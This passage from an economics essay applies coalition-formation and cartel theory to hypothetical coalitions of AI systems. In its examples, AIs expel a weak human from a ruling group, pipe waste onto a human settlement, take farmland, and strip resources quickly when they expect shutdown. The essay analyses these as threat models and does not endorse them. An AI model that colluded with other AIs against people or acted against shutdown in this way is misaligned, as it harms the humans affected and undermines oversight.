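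Francis Bloch's 1996 game also has players propose coalitions in turn, but it fixes in advance how a coalition divides its gains. If ten firms played it in the cartel example, one would stay out and earn 16, while the other nine would form a cartel and earn about 1.8 each. The nine accept this because if a second firm dropped out, a cartel of the remaining eight would not be worth forming, and all ten firms would compete and earn 1.2 each.

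In the cartel and pollution examples, the outsiders benefit. They could have joined but stayed out because others were doing the work. A town that receives the waste of ten industries is more like the firm outside the electricity pool, because it has trouble getting in.

### Open doors and admission by consent

The firm outside the pool joins if the pool must accept every applicant. If the members can refuse, they will, because a fourth member would cut their earnings from 8 to 7. Yi (1997), in *Stable coalition structures with externalities*, compared an open-membership game with Bloch's game, in which every member must consent, and with Ray and Vohra's walk-out rule. When coalitions harm outsiders, open admission tends to bring everybody in, while rules that give members a veto often leave some out.

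When coalitions help outsiders, the comparison is reversed. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) shows that agreements are easier to sustain if members control admission, and easier still if forming a coalition takes more consensus. In the ten-region example, a member of the coalition of eight gets 36, and it would get 53.5 by leaving if the other seven carried on. But if the agreement needs all eight signatures and lapses when one member withdraws, the other seven would then act separately and the region that left would get only 11.5, so it stays. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* reaches a similar result for firms that share research. When much of the research leaks to non-members, exclusive membership leads to more investment than open membership, but a coalition of the whole industry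 is rare under either rule.

The two results suggest a trade-off for people facing a coalition of AI systems. A veto over membership can make the systems' cooperation on a shared problem more durable, but it also lets them keep people out when the agreement is about where to put the waste.

An outsider can sometimes overcome a veto by compensating the members. The fourth firm gains 6 by joining the pool, and its entry costs the three members 1 each, so it could pay them 3 in total and still come out ahead. This works only if the members' combined loss is smaller than the firm's gain. If its entry cost each member 3, the firm would have to pay 9 to gain 6, and it would stay out of the pool.

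*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for a group's value under which admitting a weak agent can leave a strong one worse off. Each agent has scores for skills such as mathematics and factual knowledge. A group's value is its best score on each skill, averaged over the skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × s^1.3 for s members, and the members split the result equally. One agent in the paper's worked example scores 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40, so it is worth 0.31 on its own. If a weak agent that scores 0.1 on everything, and is worth −0.05 alone, joined it, the pair would be worth only 0.09, or about 0.045 each, because the weak agent would raise the coordination cost without improving the best score on any skill. The weak agent would gain from joining, but the strong one would lose most of its value.

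If anyone may join any group, a weak agent can keep following a strong one into each new group, and the strong one can keep leaving. Guo and colleagues note that such cycles can prevent any partition from being stable under free entry. Requiring the receiving group's consent ends the cycle by leaving the weak agent on its own. Equal division makes this result harsher than necessary, since a group might admit a weak agent that accepted a smaller share. Even with a smaller share, a person who worked slowly and had no skill the machines lacked would make coordination harder without raising the group's scores. She would need to bring something else, such as a permit or land that the machines could not simply take.

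Outsiders that the members don't trust have to promise more to join. Suppose the fourth firm can pay its 3 only after it has joined, and the members think there is one chance in four that it will. They will value its promise at a quarter of the amount promised, so it would have to promise 12, which is more than the 7 it will earn. Even a perfectly honest outsider has this problem if it can't prove its honesty. AI systems that can inspect each other's code might value each other's promises at close to the full amount and heavily discount a human's.

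It also matters who gets to make an offer. In the framework of Ray and Vohra's survey, a group whose turn it is chooses which partners to invite, and the partners may accept or refuse. Someone who never gets a turn or an invitation plays no part in the outcome, whatever she would have been willing to give up. Montero compared bargaining in which each proposer is chosen at random with Ray and Vohra's earlier model, in which the first person to reject an offer makes the next one. Random selection tends to give the proposer a large advantage, while the earlier model's rule tends to favour those who respond. If AI systems finished a round of offers before a person had read the first one, the AI systems would always be the proposers, and people could at best respond.

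### Coalitions that rest on power

The models described so far assume that members keep their agreements. Ray and Vohra deliberately set enforcement aside to focus on how coalitions form. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, a 2008 paper about ruling groups such as juntas, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin assume instead that nobody can make a binding promise. In their model, a group that holds a majority of the power can expel everyone else.

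Each player i has a fixed amount of power, γ_i. Inside a group X, a subgroup wins if its members hold more than half of X's total power, though the paper also allows for higher thresholds. The rule for which groups last builds up from the smallest:

- A single player always lasts.
- For a larger group X, list every smaller subgroup that wins inside X and would itself last. If the list is empty, X lasts.
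- If the list is not empty, the subgroup on it with the least total power takes over.

The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so a member gets a larger share when the other members are weaker.

If three AI systems, A, B and C, have power 3, 4 and 5, any two can expel the third, since even A and B together outweigh C. But no pair lasts, because the stronger member holds more than half of the pair's power and will expel the weaker. If B and C expelled A, C would then expel B, so B refuses to take part. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason, and no system has a majority alone, so all three stay. This formalizes an old idea that members of a group spare the weak for fear of being expelled next.

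A human now joins them. No pair lasts here either, so the outcome depends on which groups of three last. A group of three lasts if its strongest member has no more power than the other two combined.

| Group | Human has power 0.1 | Human has power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs 3, 4 and 5 | Lasts, total 12 | Lasts, total 12 |
| Human, AIs 3 and 4 | 4 outweighs 3.1 | Lasts, total 8.5 |
| Human, AIs 3 and 5 | 5 outweighs 3.1 | 5 outweighs 4.5 |
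| Human, AIs 4 and 5 | 5 outweighs 4.1 | Lasts, total 10.5 |

Each group of three wins against the player it leaves out. When the human has power 0.1, the only group of three that lasts is the AI systems, who expel her. When she has power 1.5, three groups could last, and the one with the least combined power takes over. It consists of the human and the AIs with power 3 and 4, who expel the strongest AI.

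Suppose two AIs have powers of 4 and 3, and a person has a power of 1.5. The weaker AI protects her because if it helped the stronger AI expel her, the stronger AI would then expel it. Together, she and the weaker AI have a power of 4.5, which is enough to hold the stronger AI in check. If her power were 0.1, she would be no use to the weaker AI, because their combined 3.1 would not stop the stronger AI from expelling them both. She needs a power of at least 1 to bring their combined power up to 4.

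More power than that doesn't always make her safer. From 1 up to 5, she stays in the ruling group, apart from some exact ties. With power between 5 and 12, she is expelled by the three AI systems, which are then the weakest lasting group with a majority. Above 12, she has more power than all three combined and rules alone.

### How fragile the human's place is

For three AI systems that would last on their own, the threshold is the smaller of the gaps between the weakest and the middle system and between the middle and the strongest. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, both gaps are 1. If the weakest improves from 3 to 3.9, the threshold falls to 0.1. If it declines to 2, the threshold stays at 1, and a human with power 1.5 rules with 4 and 5, who expel the weakest AI. If it declines to 1.2, they expel the human instead. AIs 4 and 5 could last with either of the two weaker players, and they now keep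 the weakest AI because that group has less total power. The human loses her place because another system became weaker, though her own power is unchanged. The model assumes that all players know everyone's power exactly. Near the threshold, a small mistake by the AI systems about how much she could do to stop them would decide whether they kept her.

The threshold also depends on the majority needed to expel someone. If the rule required more than two-thirds of the power instead of more than half, the AI systems with power 4 and 5 would still expel a human with power 0.1, this time along with the system with power 3. If she had power 1.5, she and all three AI systems would stay, because 4 and 5 would hold exactly two-thirds of the total, which is not enough.

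Promises among the AI systems would harm the human much more. Suppose the AIs with power 3 and 4 could commit never to expel each other, perhaps by reading each other's programs. Their combined power of 7 exceeds the 6.5 held by the human and the strongest AI, so they could expel both and share everything. If all three AI systems merged into one, a human would need power above 12 to be safe. The human's place in the ruling group depends on the AI systems being unable to trust one another, and the arguments that machines will cooperate easily are mostly arguments that they will learn to do so.

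Two AI systems with exactly equal power, such as identical copies, can last as a pair without promising not to expel each other, since neither has a majority over the other. If three AI systems had power 4, 4 and 5 and a human had 1.5, the equal pair would hold 8 of the total 14.5 and expel both the strongest AI and the human. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin set such ties aside as special cases, which is reasonable for politicians but less so for software that runs in many copies on identical hardware.

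Ties have an even stranger effect with ten AI systems. Suppose each has a power of about 1, with differences of no more than 1 per cent, and the human has 0.1. The 2008 paper shows that among near-equals only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. Without the human, seven of the ten AI systems would expel the other three. With her, a group of six AI systems and the human can also last, because if three of the six tried to expel the other three, she could side against them and they would lose by 3.1 to 3. This group has less total power than a group of seven AI systems, so it takes over, with her included. But if the ten systems have exactly equal power, groups of two, four and eight can last, and eight of them rule without her, so a difference in power too small for anyone to notice would decide whether she is included.

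The robust finding is that coalition members keep a weaker partner when they need her to restrain someone stronger. This gives people some protection if power is divided among AI systems and those systems cannot commit to each other, but very little if either condition fails. Neither 1 nor any other number here is a forecast of how much power people need.

### Pillage and the jungle

In James Jordan's *Pillage and Property* (2006), players also fear being next, but power can change hands. In one version of the model, players divide a fixed amount of wealth, a group's power equals its total wealth, and any group can rob a weaker one at no cost. Suppose three players hold a half, a quarter and a quarter. The richest could rob one of the others if the third stood aside, but would then hold three-quarters and could rob the third as well. The third player therefore defends the victim, and their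 combined half is enough to prevent the robbery.

In every division in Jordan's stable set, each player's share is nothing, everything, a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on. If the shares are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the player with 0.45 robs the poorest. The richest has no reason to step in, since the two remaining players then hold 0.5 each and neither can rob the other. If the poorest player is a human and the others are AI systems, she loses everything because taking her share makes the two AI systems equal. If she held a quarter and the AI systems held a half and a quarter, she would keep her share, because the smaller AI system would need her.

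*Equilibrium in the Jungle*, published by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in 2007, models a world without alliances. Its players are strictly ranked by strength, and each can take goods from anyone weaker, up to the amount they can use. The strongest player takes the best bundle within that limit, the next takes the best of what remains, and so on. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this outcome is efficient in the economic sense, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. An outcome can be efficient in this sense even if it leaves the weakest with very little.

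Suppose three AI systems and one human divide ten plots of farmland, and the human chooses last. If each AI system can use up to three plots for solar panels, they take nine and leave her one on which to grow food. If each can use four, the first two take eight, the third takes the remaining two, and she gets none. The AI systems have nothing against her, but none needs her as an ally, so she gets only the land they have no use for.

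## Whether a coalition harms outsiders more, less or sooner

The human who chooses last gets little or no land even though the AI systems in the jungle never cooperate. To find a coalition's effect on people, we have to compare it with what the same AI systems would do as rivals. A coalition can leave people better or worse off than rivalry would, and in the example economists know best, some outsiders gain.

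### Cartels that sell less

A cartel raises its price by selling less, and factories that make less usually pollute less. In the three-firm cartel example, the price is 12 minus the number of units sold. Three rivals sell 3 units each at a price of 3, while a cartel of all three sells 6 units at a price of 6. If making each unit drops one bag of soot on a nearby town, the cartel cuts the soot from 9 bags to 6. The town and the customers are both outsiders, and the town gets less soot because the cartel cuts output to double the price customers pay.

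*Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) recounts the economist James Buchanan's 1969 point that market power can offset polluters' tendency to produce too much. Suppose each bag of soot does 6 of harm. The best output for everyone combined is then 6 units, because buyers would value a seventh at less than the harm it does, and the cartel sells 6. Buchanan also showed that a pollution tax, the usual remedy, can make matters worse when the polluter is a monopolist. A tax of 6 per unit would cut the cartel's sales to 3 units, eliminating three that buyers valued at more than the harm they did.

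The cartel produces the best output only because of the numbers in this example. If each bag causes harm of 3, the three rivals already sell the right amount and the cartel sells too little. If each bag causes harm of 20, the firms should make nothing, but the cartel still sells 6 units. A cartel bases its cut in output on what customers will pay, so it reduces the town's soot by the same amount however harmful the soot is.

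### Oil that stays in the ground for longer

People often attribute the saying "The monopolist is the environmentalist's best friend" to Milton Friedman. The usual example is oil, because OPEC's member countries jointly limit production. But oil is finite, and a barrel that a cartel doesn't sell this year can still be sold next year. Katayama and Abe (1998), in *Is the monopolist the friend of the conservationist?*, call the puzzle the Hotelling-Solow paradox, after the economists Harold Hotelling and Robert Solow.

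Hotelling worked out how competing owners use up a finite resource. *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía* (Solow, 1974), the Spanish version of a lecture, explains his rule that the price minus the cost of extraction has to rise at the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, owners would sell everything now and put the money in the bank, and if it rose faster, they would all leave the resource in the ground.

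Whether a monopolist extracts oil more slowly than competing owners depends on costs and on the buyers. Suppose oil sells for 10 a barrel and costs 4 to extract, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A competing owner earns 6 by selling a barrel now and will wait a year if the price rises to 10.60, because the barrel then earns 6.60, a gain of 10 per cent. For a monopolist, each extra barrel sold also lowers the price of all the others. If an extra barrel therefore adds only half its price to the monopolist's revenue, selling it now earns 5 − 4 = 1 and selling it next year earns 5.30 − 4 = 1.30. The gain from waiting is 30 per cent, far above the interest rate, so the monopolist holds oil back.

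If extraction costs nothing, the advantage disappears. The competing owner then waits for a price of 11, and the monopolist's extra barrel is worth 5 now and 5.50 next year, also a 10 per cent rise. Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, proved that in this case the monopolist sells at the same pace as competitors would, provided that buyers' sensitivity to price never changes. A monopolist sells more slowly if buyers will become more sensitive to price, for instance because substitutes appear, and faster if they will become less sensitive. In all of Stiglitz's cases the monopolist eventually sells all the oil, so a slower pace only delays the pollution. Later generations also pay less for oil because the present one paid more.

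To estimate the delay, Asker and colleagues used data on the costs and reserves of about 41,000 oil fields to simulate the order in which competing owners would have drained them, cheapest first. They compared this with actual production from 1970 to 2021. In 1980, for example, competition would have cut the price of a barrel from $94.90 to $11.10. Over the whole period, competitive owners would have released about 67.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly four years of current emissions from oil. Avoiding those emissions reduced warming by between 0.02 and 0.03 °C.

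OPEC's restraint also gave dirtier producers more of the market. Burning a barrel of oil releases the same amount of carbon wherever it comes from, but emissions from extraction and refining vary. Asker and colleagues estimate lifetime emissions of about 0.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a Saudi barrel, 0.57 for an American one and 0.63 for a Canadian one. They also estimate that the lower output avoided $5.6 trillion of climate damage and the switch to dirtier fields added back $1.5 trillion.

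The estimate probably overstates how much the cartel reduced emissions. The simulated market has no taxes, subsidies or politics, so part of the difference between it and the actual market comes from governments outside OPEC. The simulation also assumes that owners will eventually drain every field, so some of the extra carbon in the competitive market is carbon that actual producers will release later. The working paper has not gone through peer review.

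Benchekroun, van der Meijden and Withagen (2020), in *OPEC, Unconventional Oil and Climate Change*, found a far larger cost from the switch to dirty oil. In their model, a cartel owns 1,212 billion barrels that cost $18 each to extract. Small outside producers own another 620 billion barrels, which cost $62.50 each and carry 38 per cent more carbon. Producers eventually sell every barrel, so the climate damage depends only on the timing. If the cartel slowed production without changing the order of extraction, the damage would be 4.8 per cent lower than on the path that is best for society. But high prices let the outside producers start early, which makes the damage 5.3 per cent higher than on that path.

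Even so, the cartel in this model does less climate damage than perfect competition would. It would do more if outside oil carried over 1.45 times as much carbon as the cartel's, but Benchekroun and colleagues assume a ratio of 1.38. The gaps between countries are much smaller in Asker and colleagues' data, where Canadian oil carries about 1.17 times as much carbon as Saudi oil. This largely explains why Asker and colleagues see the dirtier barrels as a minor cost. Benchekroun and colleagues warn that their stylised model is useful only for comparing the size of the effects.

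If AI systems agreed to produce less, customers would turn to producers outside the agreement. The air would be cleaner near the members' factories but might not improve near the others.

### Members who buy from one another

A cartel limits output so that it can charge customers more. Members that use their own output have no such reason to limit it. Suppose the three firms stop selling to the public and use the goods themselves, valuing each unit as the customers did. The cartel stopped at six units, but a seventh is worth about 5 to the firms and costs nothing to produce in this example. They therefore continue to 12 units, beyond which another unit is worth nothing to them. This doubles both output and soot compared with the cartel.

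Agreements between a supplier and its buyer can also raise output. For example, a mine might be the only source of an ore, and a factory the only one able to turn that ore into goods. Demand is the same as before, and neither firm has other costs. Acting separately, the mine charges 6 for the ore in each unit, and the factory adds a margin of 3 and sells 3 units at a price of 9. The mine earns 18 and the factory 9. If they act together, they charge one margin instead of two, sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36 between them. Customers are also better off, but a village next to the mine gets twice as much dust because output has doubled.

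Critch's ten industries are mostly related in this way, since mines supply manufacturers, utilities supply mines and freight companies serve them all. If a coalition ran the whole chain for its own use, its output would no longer be limited by a cartel's wish for high prices or by the extra margins that separate firms add. It might still sell some goods to people and restrict their supply, which would itself be harmful if one of those goods were food.

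### Ten AI systems and a pipe

A coalition can do more harm to outsiders even if it produces less than its members would as rivals. In an invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, ten AI systems share an industrial site some way from a human settlement. An AI system that produces q units gains 20q − q²/2, so the next unit is worth 20 − q to it. Each unit leaves one unit of corrosive dust, which costs each of the ten AI systems 1 if it stays on the site. The producer can instead pipe the dust to the settlement, which costs the producer 4.5 per unit and the humans 20.

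A system that acts alone loses 1 for each unit of its own dust and ignores the harm to the other nine. It produces until the next unit is worth only 1 to it, which happens at 19 units. Sending a unit through the pipe would lose it 4.5 and save it only 1, so no system uses the pipe and the humans are safe. The site fills with 190 units of dust, and each AI system gains 199.5 from production, loses 190 to the dust and ends up with 9.5.

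If five of the systems form a coalition, they count the harm to all five. Leaving a unit of dust on the site then costs the members 5 in total, so they pay 4.5 to pipe it to the settlement instead. Each member produces until the next unit is worth 4.5, at 15.5 units. The members produce less than before, but they send 77.5 units of dust to the settlement, where it does 1,550 of damage.

| | Output of each member | Each member ends up with | Dust on the site | Harm to humans |
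|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 19 | 9.5 | 190 | 0 |
| Coalition of five, no pipe | 15 | 17.5 | 170 | 0 |
| Coalition of five, with pipe | 15.5 | 25.1 | 95 | 1,550 |
| Coalition of ten, with pipe | 15.5 | 120.1 | 0 | 3,100 |

The coalition of five is internally stable. If one left, the other four would lose only 4 for each unit of dust on the site, which is less than the price of the pipe, so they would stop using it. They would produce 16 units each and leave all 64 units of dust on the site, where it would harm the departing system. That system would end up with 21.5, compared with 25.1 inside the coalition.

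Without a pipe, the coalition of five breaks up, because a member gets 17.5 and would still get 21.5 by leaving. The largest stable coalition then has three members, so the ability to harm humans keeps the five together. Forming the coalition of five takes some coordination, though. A fourth system that joined a coalition of three would go from 15.5 to 14, because a coalition of four does not use the pipe, so two systems would have to join at once.

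The five AI systems outside the coalition do best, ending up with 104.5 each, because they still produce 19 units each while the dust at the site has halved. The agreement therefore helps them but harms the humans, who are also outside it. The ten AI systems together gain about 553, while the humans lose 1,550.

The coalition does 20 of harm for each unit of dust to save itself 0.5, the difference between 5 and 4.5. If the humans could bargain, they could pay the five members slightly more than 0.5 per unit, about 39 in all, to leave the dust on the site. The other AI systems would then have reason to pay for the pipe, since 77.5 more units of dust would cost them about 388 in total. But the humans have 1,550 at stake and could outbid them. The deal fails if the humans have nothing the AI systems want, or if the coalition takes the money and makes a bigger threat the next day.

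Raising the price of the pipe does not reliably help the humans. At 4.9 per unit, each member of a coalition of five gets 19 but would get 21.5 by leaving, so the coalition breaks up and the humans are safe. At 5.2, a coalition of five would not use the pipe, but a coalition of six would. The coalition of six holds together because each member gets 33.5 and would get 29.5 by leaving, and the humans suffer 1,776 of damage, more than when the pipe cost 4.5. No coalition that uses the pipe holds together at prices between about 5.5 and 6, or above about 6.1.

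This all assumes that members are free to leave. If the AI systems can make binding commitments, for instance by reading each other's programs, all ten can cooperate and will use the pipe at any price below 10. At a price of 4.5, each then gets 120.1, more than twelve times what it gets without a coalition, and together they do twice as much damage to the humans as the coalition of five.

### Waste that nobody can move

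Suppose the pollutant is a gas that spreads everywhere, instead of dust, so nobody can send it elsewhere. Each unit does 1 of harm to each AI system, as the dust did, and 20 to the humans. Ten rivals release 190 units and do 3,800 of harm to the humans. A coalition of all ten counts the harm to all its members, which is 10 per unit, so each member releases 10 units instead of 19. The harm to the humans falls by 1,800, to 2,000, even though the members did not make the agreement for the humans' sake.

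The coalition's cut in production is still much smaller than the humans need. The first unit an AI system produces is worth about 20 to it, but the gas from that unit does 30 of harm, 10 to the AI systems and 20 to the humans. Anyone who counted all the harm would stop production entirely, but the coalition counts only the third that falls on the AI systems, so it halves production instead.

The protective coalition is also harder to keep together than the one with the pipe. It gains the same as the coalition without a pipe, so if members can leave freely it holds with three at most, and even those three are no better off staying than leaving. Three members cut the harm to the humans from 3,800 to 3,680, about 3 per cent. Ray and Vohra's work suggests that larger coalitions can survive if members foresee that one departure will set off others. Binding promises would keep all ten in, so AI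 systems that can make them would protect the humans much better here, but would also harm them much more when there is a pipe.

As with the smelter's filter and chimney, the effect on outsiders depends on which way of dealing with the waste is cheapest for the members. Suppose someone invents a dust filter that costs 4.4 per unit. The coalition of five will fit it instead of using the pipe at 4.5, and the settlement will suffer no damage. If the filter costs 4.6, the coalition will use the pipe and the damage will be 1,550 again.

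In this model, adding members makes putting up with the waste more expensive, but it doesn't change whether the pipe or the filter is cheaper. A larger coalition therefore has more reason to act, but is no more likely to act in a way that spares people. Subsidies for filters or fines for using the pipe can protect the settlement, provided the AI systems respond to them.

The coalition has no effect in two cases. The first is waste that harms no member, like the solvent in the groundwater. The second is dust that costs less than 1 per unit to move, because every AI system will then use the pipe without any agreement, and the humans will suffer as much as they would under a coalition. Finding out how often real polluters are in the position of the five AI systems would require looking at the records of cartels and treaties.

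### Harm that comes sooner

The size of the economy was fixed in all these examples, but cooperation can also change how fast it grows. Rivals spend money on guarding their sites, suing each other and repeating each other's research. Suppose machines worth 100 earn 60 a year after running costs. If their owners spend 30 of that on rivalry and invest the other 30 in new machines, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year. If they make peace, cut that spending to 10 and invest the other 50, it grows by 50 per cent. Both rates are assumptions and far outside experience. For comparison, oil consumption grew by an average of 1.3 per cent a year from 1970 to 2021, according to Asker and colleagues.

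Waste heat is one example of how the difference could affect habitability. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The world uses about 620 exajoules of primary energy a year, an average of about 20 terawatts. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight and absorbs roughly 70 per cent of it, or about 120,000 terawatts. One per cent of that is 1,200 terawatts, 60 times present energy use.

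If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches 60 times its present level after ln 60 / ln(1 + g) years. This is about 16 years at 30 per cent growth and 10 years at 50 per cent. At 1.3 per cent it would take more than 300 years.

Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, 1,200 terawatts is about 2.4 watts per square metre, around three-fifths of the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists expect a doubling to warm the planet by about 3 °C, so the waste heat alone would eventually add a little under 2 °C, though the oceans would delay much of the warming for decades. But at 50 per cent growth, energy use would rise another tenfold in less than six years.

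At these growth rates, more efficient technology would delay the harm only briefly. If a coalition's output grew by 50 per cent a year, halving the energy it needed per unit of output would put off the 1,200-terawatt mark by less than two years. To reach the mark no sooner than rivals who grew by 30 per cent, it would have to cut its energy use per unit by almost nine-tenths. A peaceful and efficient group of AI systems could therefore overheat its neighbours sooner than a less efficient group whose members fight each other.

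The calculation applies to nuclear power, geothermal power and fossil fuels, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Fossil fuels would also warm the planet through carbon dioxide long before their heat mattered. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. But at an average of 40 watts per square metre, panels supplying 1,200 terawatts would cover 30 million square kilometres, about a fifth of all land and twice the area now under crops. With solar power, people would run short of farmland before waste heat became a problem. Growth would also slow as sites, metals and cooling water ran out, and nobody has shown that an economy of machines could grow 30 per cent a year for 16 years.

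Peace among AI systems could also slow growth, because companies like those in Critch's production web could agree to stop expanding. A coalition also has reason to use shared resources more slowly. If ten rivals pump water from one aquifer, each knows that the others will take most of what it leaves for next year, so they all pump quickly. A coalition of the ten would keep whatever it left, so people who drink from the same aquifer would have water for longer. A coalition speeds up the damage if its members had been spending their income on fighting each other, but not if they had been spending it on outgrowing each other.

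How secure the members feel also affects how soon the harm comes. Stiglitz suggested that a monopolist may find it easier to borrow and to spread its risks, and so would extract its oil more slowly than competing firms. He also noted that oil companies that thought nationalisation likely would pump too fast. An owner who faces an interest rate of 10 per cent and a one-in-five chance each year of losing a mine will leave ore in the ground only if its value rises by at least 37.5 per cent a year. AI systems that expected people to shut them down would have the same reason to take what they could at once. If people threatened a shutdown they couldn't carry out, they might only bring the harm forward.

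## What human cartels and pollution agreements did to outsiders

In the example of the ten AI systems with the pipe, invented prices determine whether the systems stay together or split up. Real cartels and treaties have left records of what their members agreed, how long the agreements lasted and who was harmed. The records are incomplete because price-fixing is illegal in most rich countries and firms try to hide it.

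### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed research on cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. In studies that compare many cartels, the average life ranges from 3.7 years, in a study that counted a new cartel whenever a key member left or joined, to 10 years, for Japanese export cartels that had government support. Many cartels collapse within a year, and some last for decades. Among cartels in nineteen industries that researchers had examined closely, the median life was six years and the mean was fourteen, partly because the diamond cartel run by De Beers lasted a century before it first broke down.

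Economists long expected cheating to destroy most cartels. Members can prevent it through enforcement, meaning responses that make cheating unprofitable, such as a price war. Suppose ten firms earn 10 each a month. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes nearly all of the 100 for one month, after which a price war leaves nobody with a profit. Keeping to the agreement is worthwhile only if each firm values next month's money at 90 per cent or more of this month's. With two firms, the threshold is 50 per cent. Members who can detect cheating and respond within an hour would easily meet this threshold, because money is worth almost as much in an hour as it is now.

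Cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels in the nineteen industries. New competitors ended just over a third, bargaining disputes about a quarter, war 15 per cent and legal action a little over a tenth. Some studies that compare many cartels attribute about half of all breakdowns to cheating and disagreement, but they count secret cheating and open quarrels over market shares together.

The cartels that lasted seldom relied on price wars to enforce their agreements. Bromine producers usually settled violations with a payment between firms, and the American sugar refiners' institute gave accused firms a hearing much like a court's. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little result, then formed a cartel with better monitoring in 1894 and another in 1906 that lasted fifty years. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels were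 much less likely to break up if they had agreed in advance how to compensate members when demand changed. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse.

These figures cover only detected cartels. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates of the share that authorities uncover fall between 10 and 33 per cent. Undetected cartels may last longer, or may be too short-lived for anyone to notice. The effect of the law is also uncertain. Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels broke up more often after 1995, when governments began to pursue them harder. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), which covers more than 500 American cartels, they found that a stronger amnesty for firms that confess made no significant difference.

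Of all outsiders, competitors who were shut out could damage a cartel most, by undercutting its prices, and the cartels knew this. Levenstein and Suslow describe a study by Fiona Scott Morton of 47 attempts to enter merchant shipping routes, in which the established lines accepted some newcomers and started price wars against others. A typical price war lasted three months and halved prices at the ports the newcomer served. Customers and people who lived near the members' factories could not break up a cartel by undercutting it, so they depended on a court or a government to act for them.

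### The case for cartels when the core is empty

Shipping lines have formed some of the longest-lived cartels, known as conferences. The three in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies each lasted at least fifty years. Some economists defend such cartels by arguing that the core of their market is empty, meaning that unrestricted competition would never reach a stable outcome. Lester Telser, an economist at the University of Chicago, developed the argument in the 1970s and 1980s.

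It applies to businesses that have to pay a large cost before they can serve anybody. For example, two ships each hold 10 containers and cost 100 per voyage. Sixteen containers need shipping, which is worth 25 per container to the owners. Both ships should sail, because shipping the six containers that don't fit on the first is worth 150 to their owners and the second voyage costs only 100. To pay for both voyages, the price must average 12.50. But at that price, either captain can offer 12, fill the ship and make a profit of 20. The other ship, left with six containers, would lose 25 by sailing, so it stays in port. Sixteen owners then compete for ten places and bid the price up towards 25. The higher price brings the second ship back, and because there are now more places than containers, the price falls again.

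If the two shipping lines agree to carry eight containers each at a price of 14 per container, each line makes a profit of 12 and all the cargo travels, so the agreement between competitors helps their customers. However, the same agreement would let them charge 24 and earn 92 each, and the customers would have no other ship to use.

George Bittlingmayer applied this reasoning in 1982 to the Addyston Pipe case, a founding case of American antitrust law. In the 1890s, six makers of cast-iron pipe shared out contracts with cities. The firm chosen to win a contract paid a bonus into a common pool, and the others submitted higher, sham bids. The courts ruled against them in 1898 and 1899. Bittlingmayer argued that foundries with high fixed costs and uneven demand could not have reached a stable competitive price, and that the cartel helped them cope. The firms merged soon after the case, which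 let them coordinate legally. In 1989, William Sjostrom compared the monopoly and empty-core explanations of shipping conferences and found that the evidence fitted the empty core better.

The legal scholar John Shepard Wiley argued in 1987 that the theory did not justify relaxing the ban on cartels. One difficulty is that a judge would need to know each firm's costs, which the firms have an incentive to overstate. Lines protecting high profits would also be expected to fight the price wars that Scott Morton studied, although a defender of conferences could reply that a newcomer with an empty ship is what upsets such a market. Long-term contracts with penalties, which Coase proposed for the two factories and the laundry, are another possible remedy and might keep both ships sailing without an agreement on price.

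The defence matters for AI-run industries because power plants, chip factories and data centres also cost a great deal to build before they sell anything. If the defence is correct, banning agreements among them could leave people with erratic supplies. But it covers only suppliers and customers, and leaves out the people living beside the port, who breathe more smoke when both ships sail.

### Agreements to clean less

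A cartel that sells less usually pollutes less if each unit causes as much pollution as before. But car makers have also agreed on how clean their cars should be, and in those cases competition would have reduced the pollution.

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Manufacturers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A smaller AdBlue tank takes up less space, but drivers must refill it more often unless the car injects less and so removes less of the nitrogen oxides. According to a letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014, and exchanged figures on average AdBlue consumption. DieselNet quotes the Commission's explanation that this removed each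 firm's uncertainty about whether its rivals would clean more than the law required.

No firm then had to worry that a competitor would win customers with a cleaner car. According to the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, buyers lost the chance to buy less polluting cars. Pedestrians and residents were also harmed because they breathed the exhaust, and since they weren't customers, they couldn't respond by refusing to buy.

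Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and paid no fine, while Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, as OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* reports. All three acknowledged taking part, but BMW maintains in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) that the talks had no influence on its cars. The Commission did not have to disprove this. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) explains that the infringement was "by object", meaning the agreement itself was illegal whether or not anyone carried it out. The case therefore gives no estimate of how much extra nitrogen oxide the cars released.

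The Commission's letter also lists forms of cooperation that it saw no reason to act against. The firms had developed a common software platform for dosing the solution, standardised the filler neck so that every pump and bottle would fit, and agreed minimum quality requirements for parts, which each firm remained free to exceed. The same companies, often in the same meetings, were making some agreements that helped to reduce pollution and others that prolonged it.

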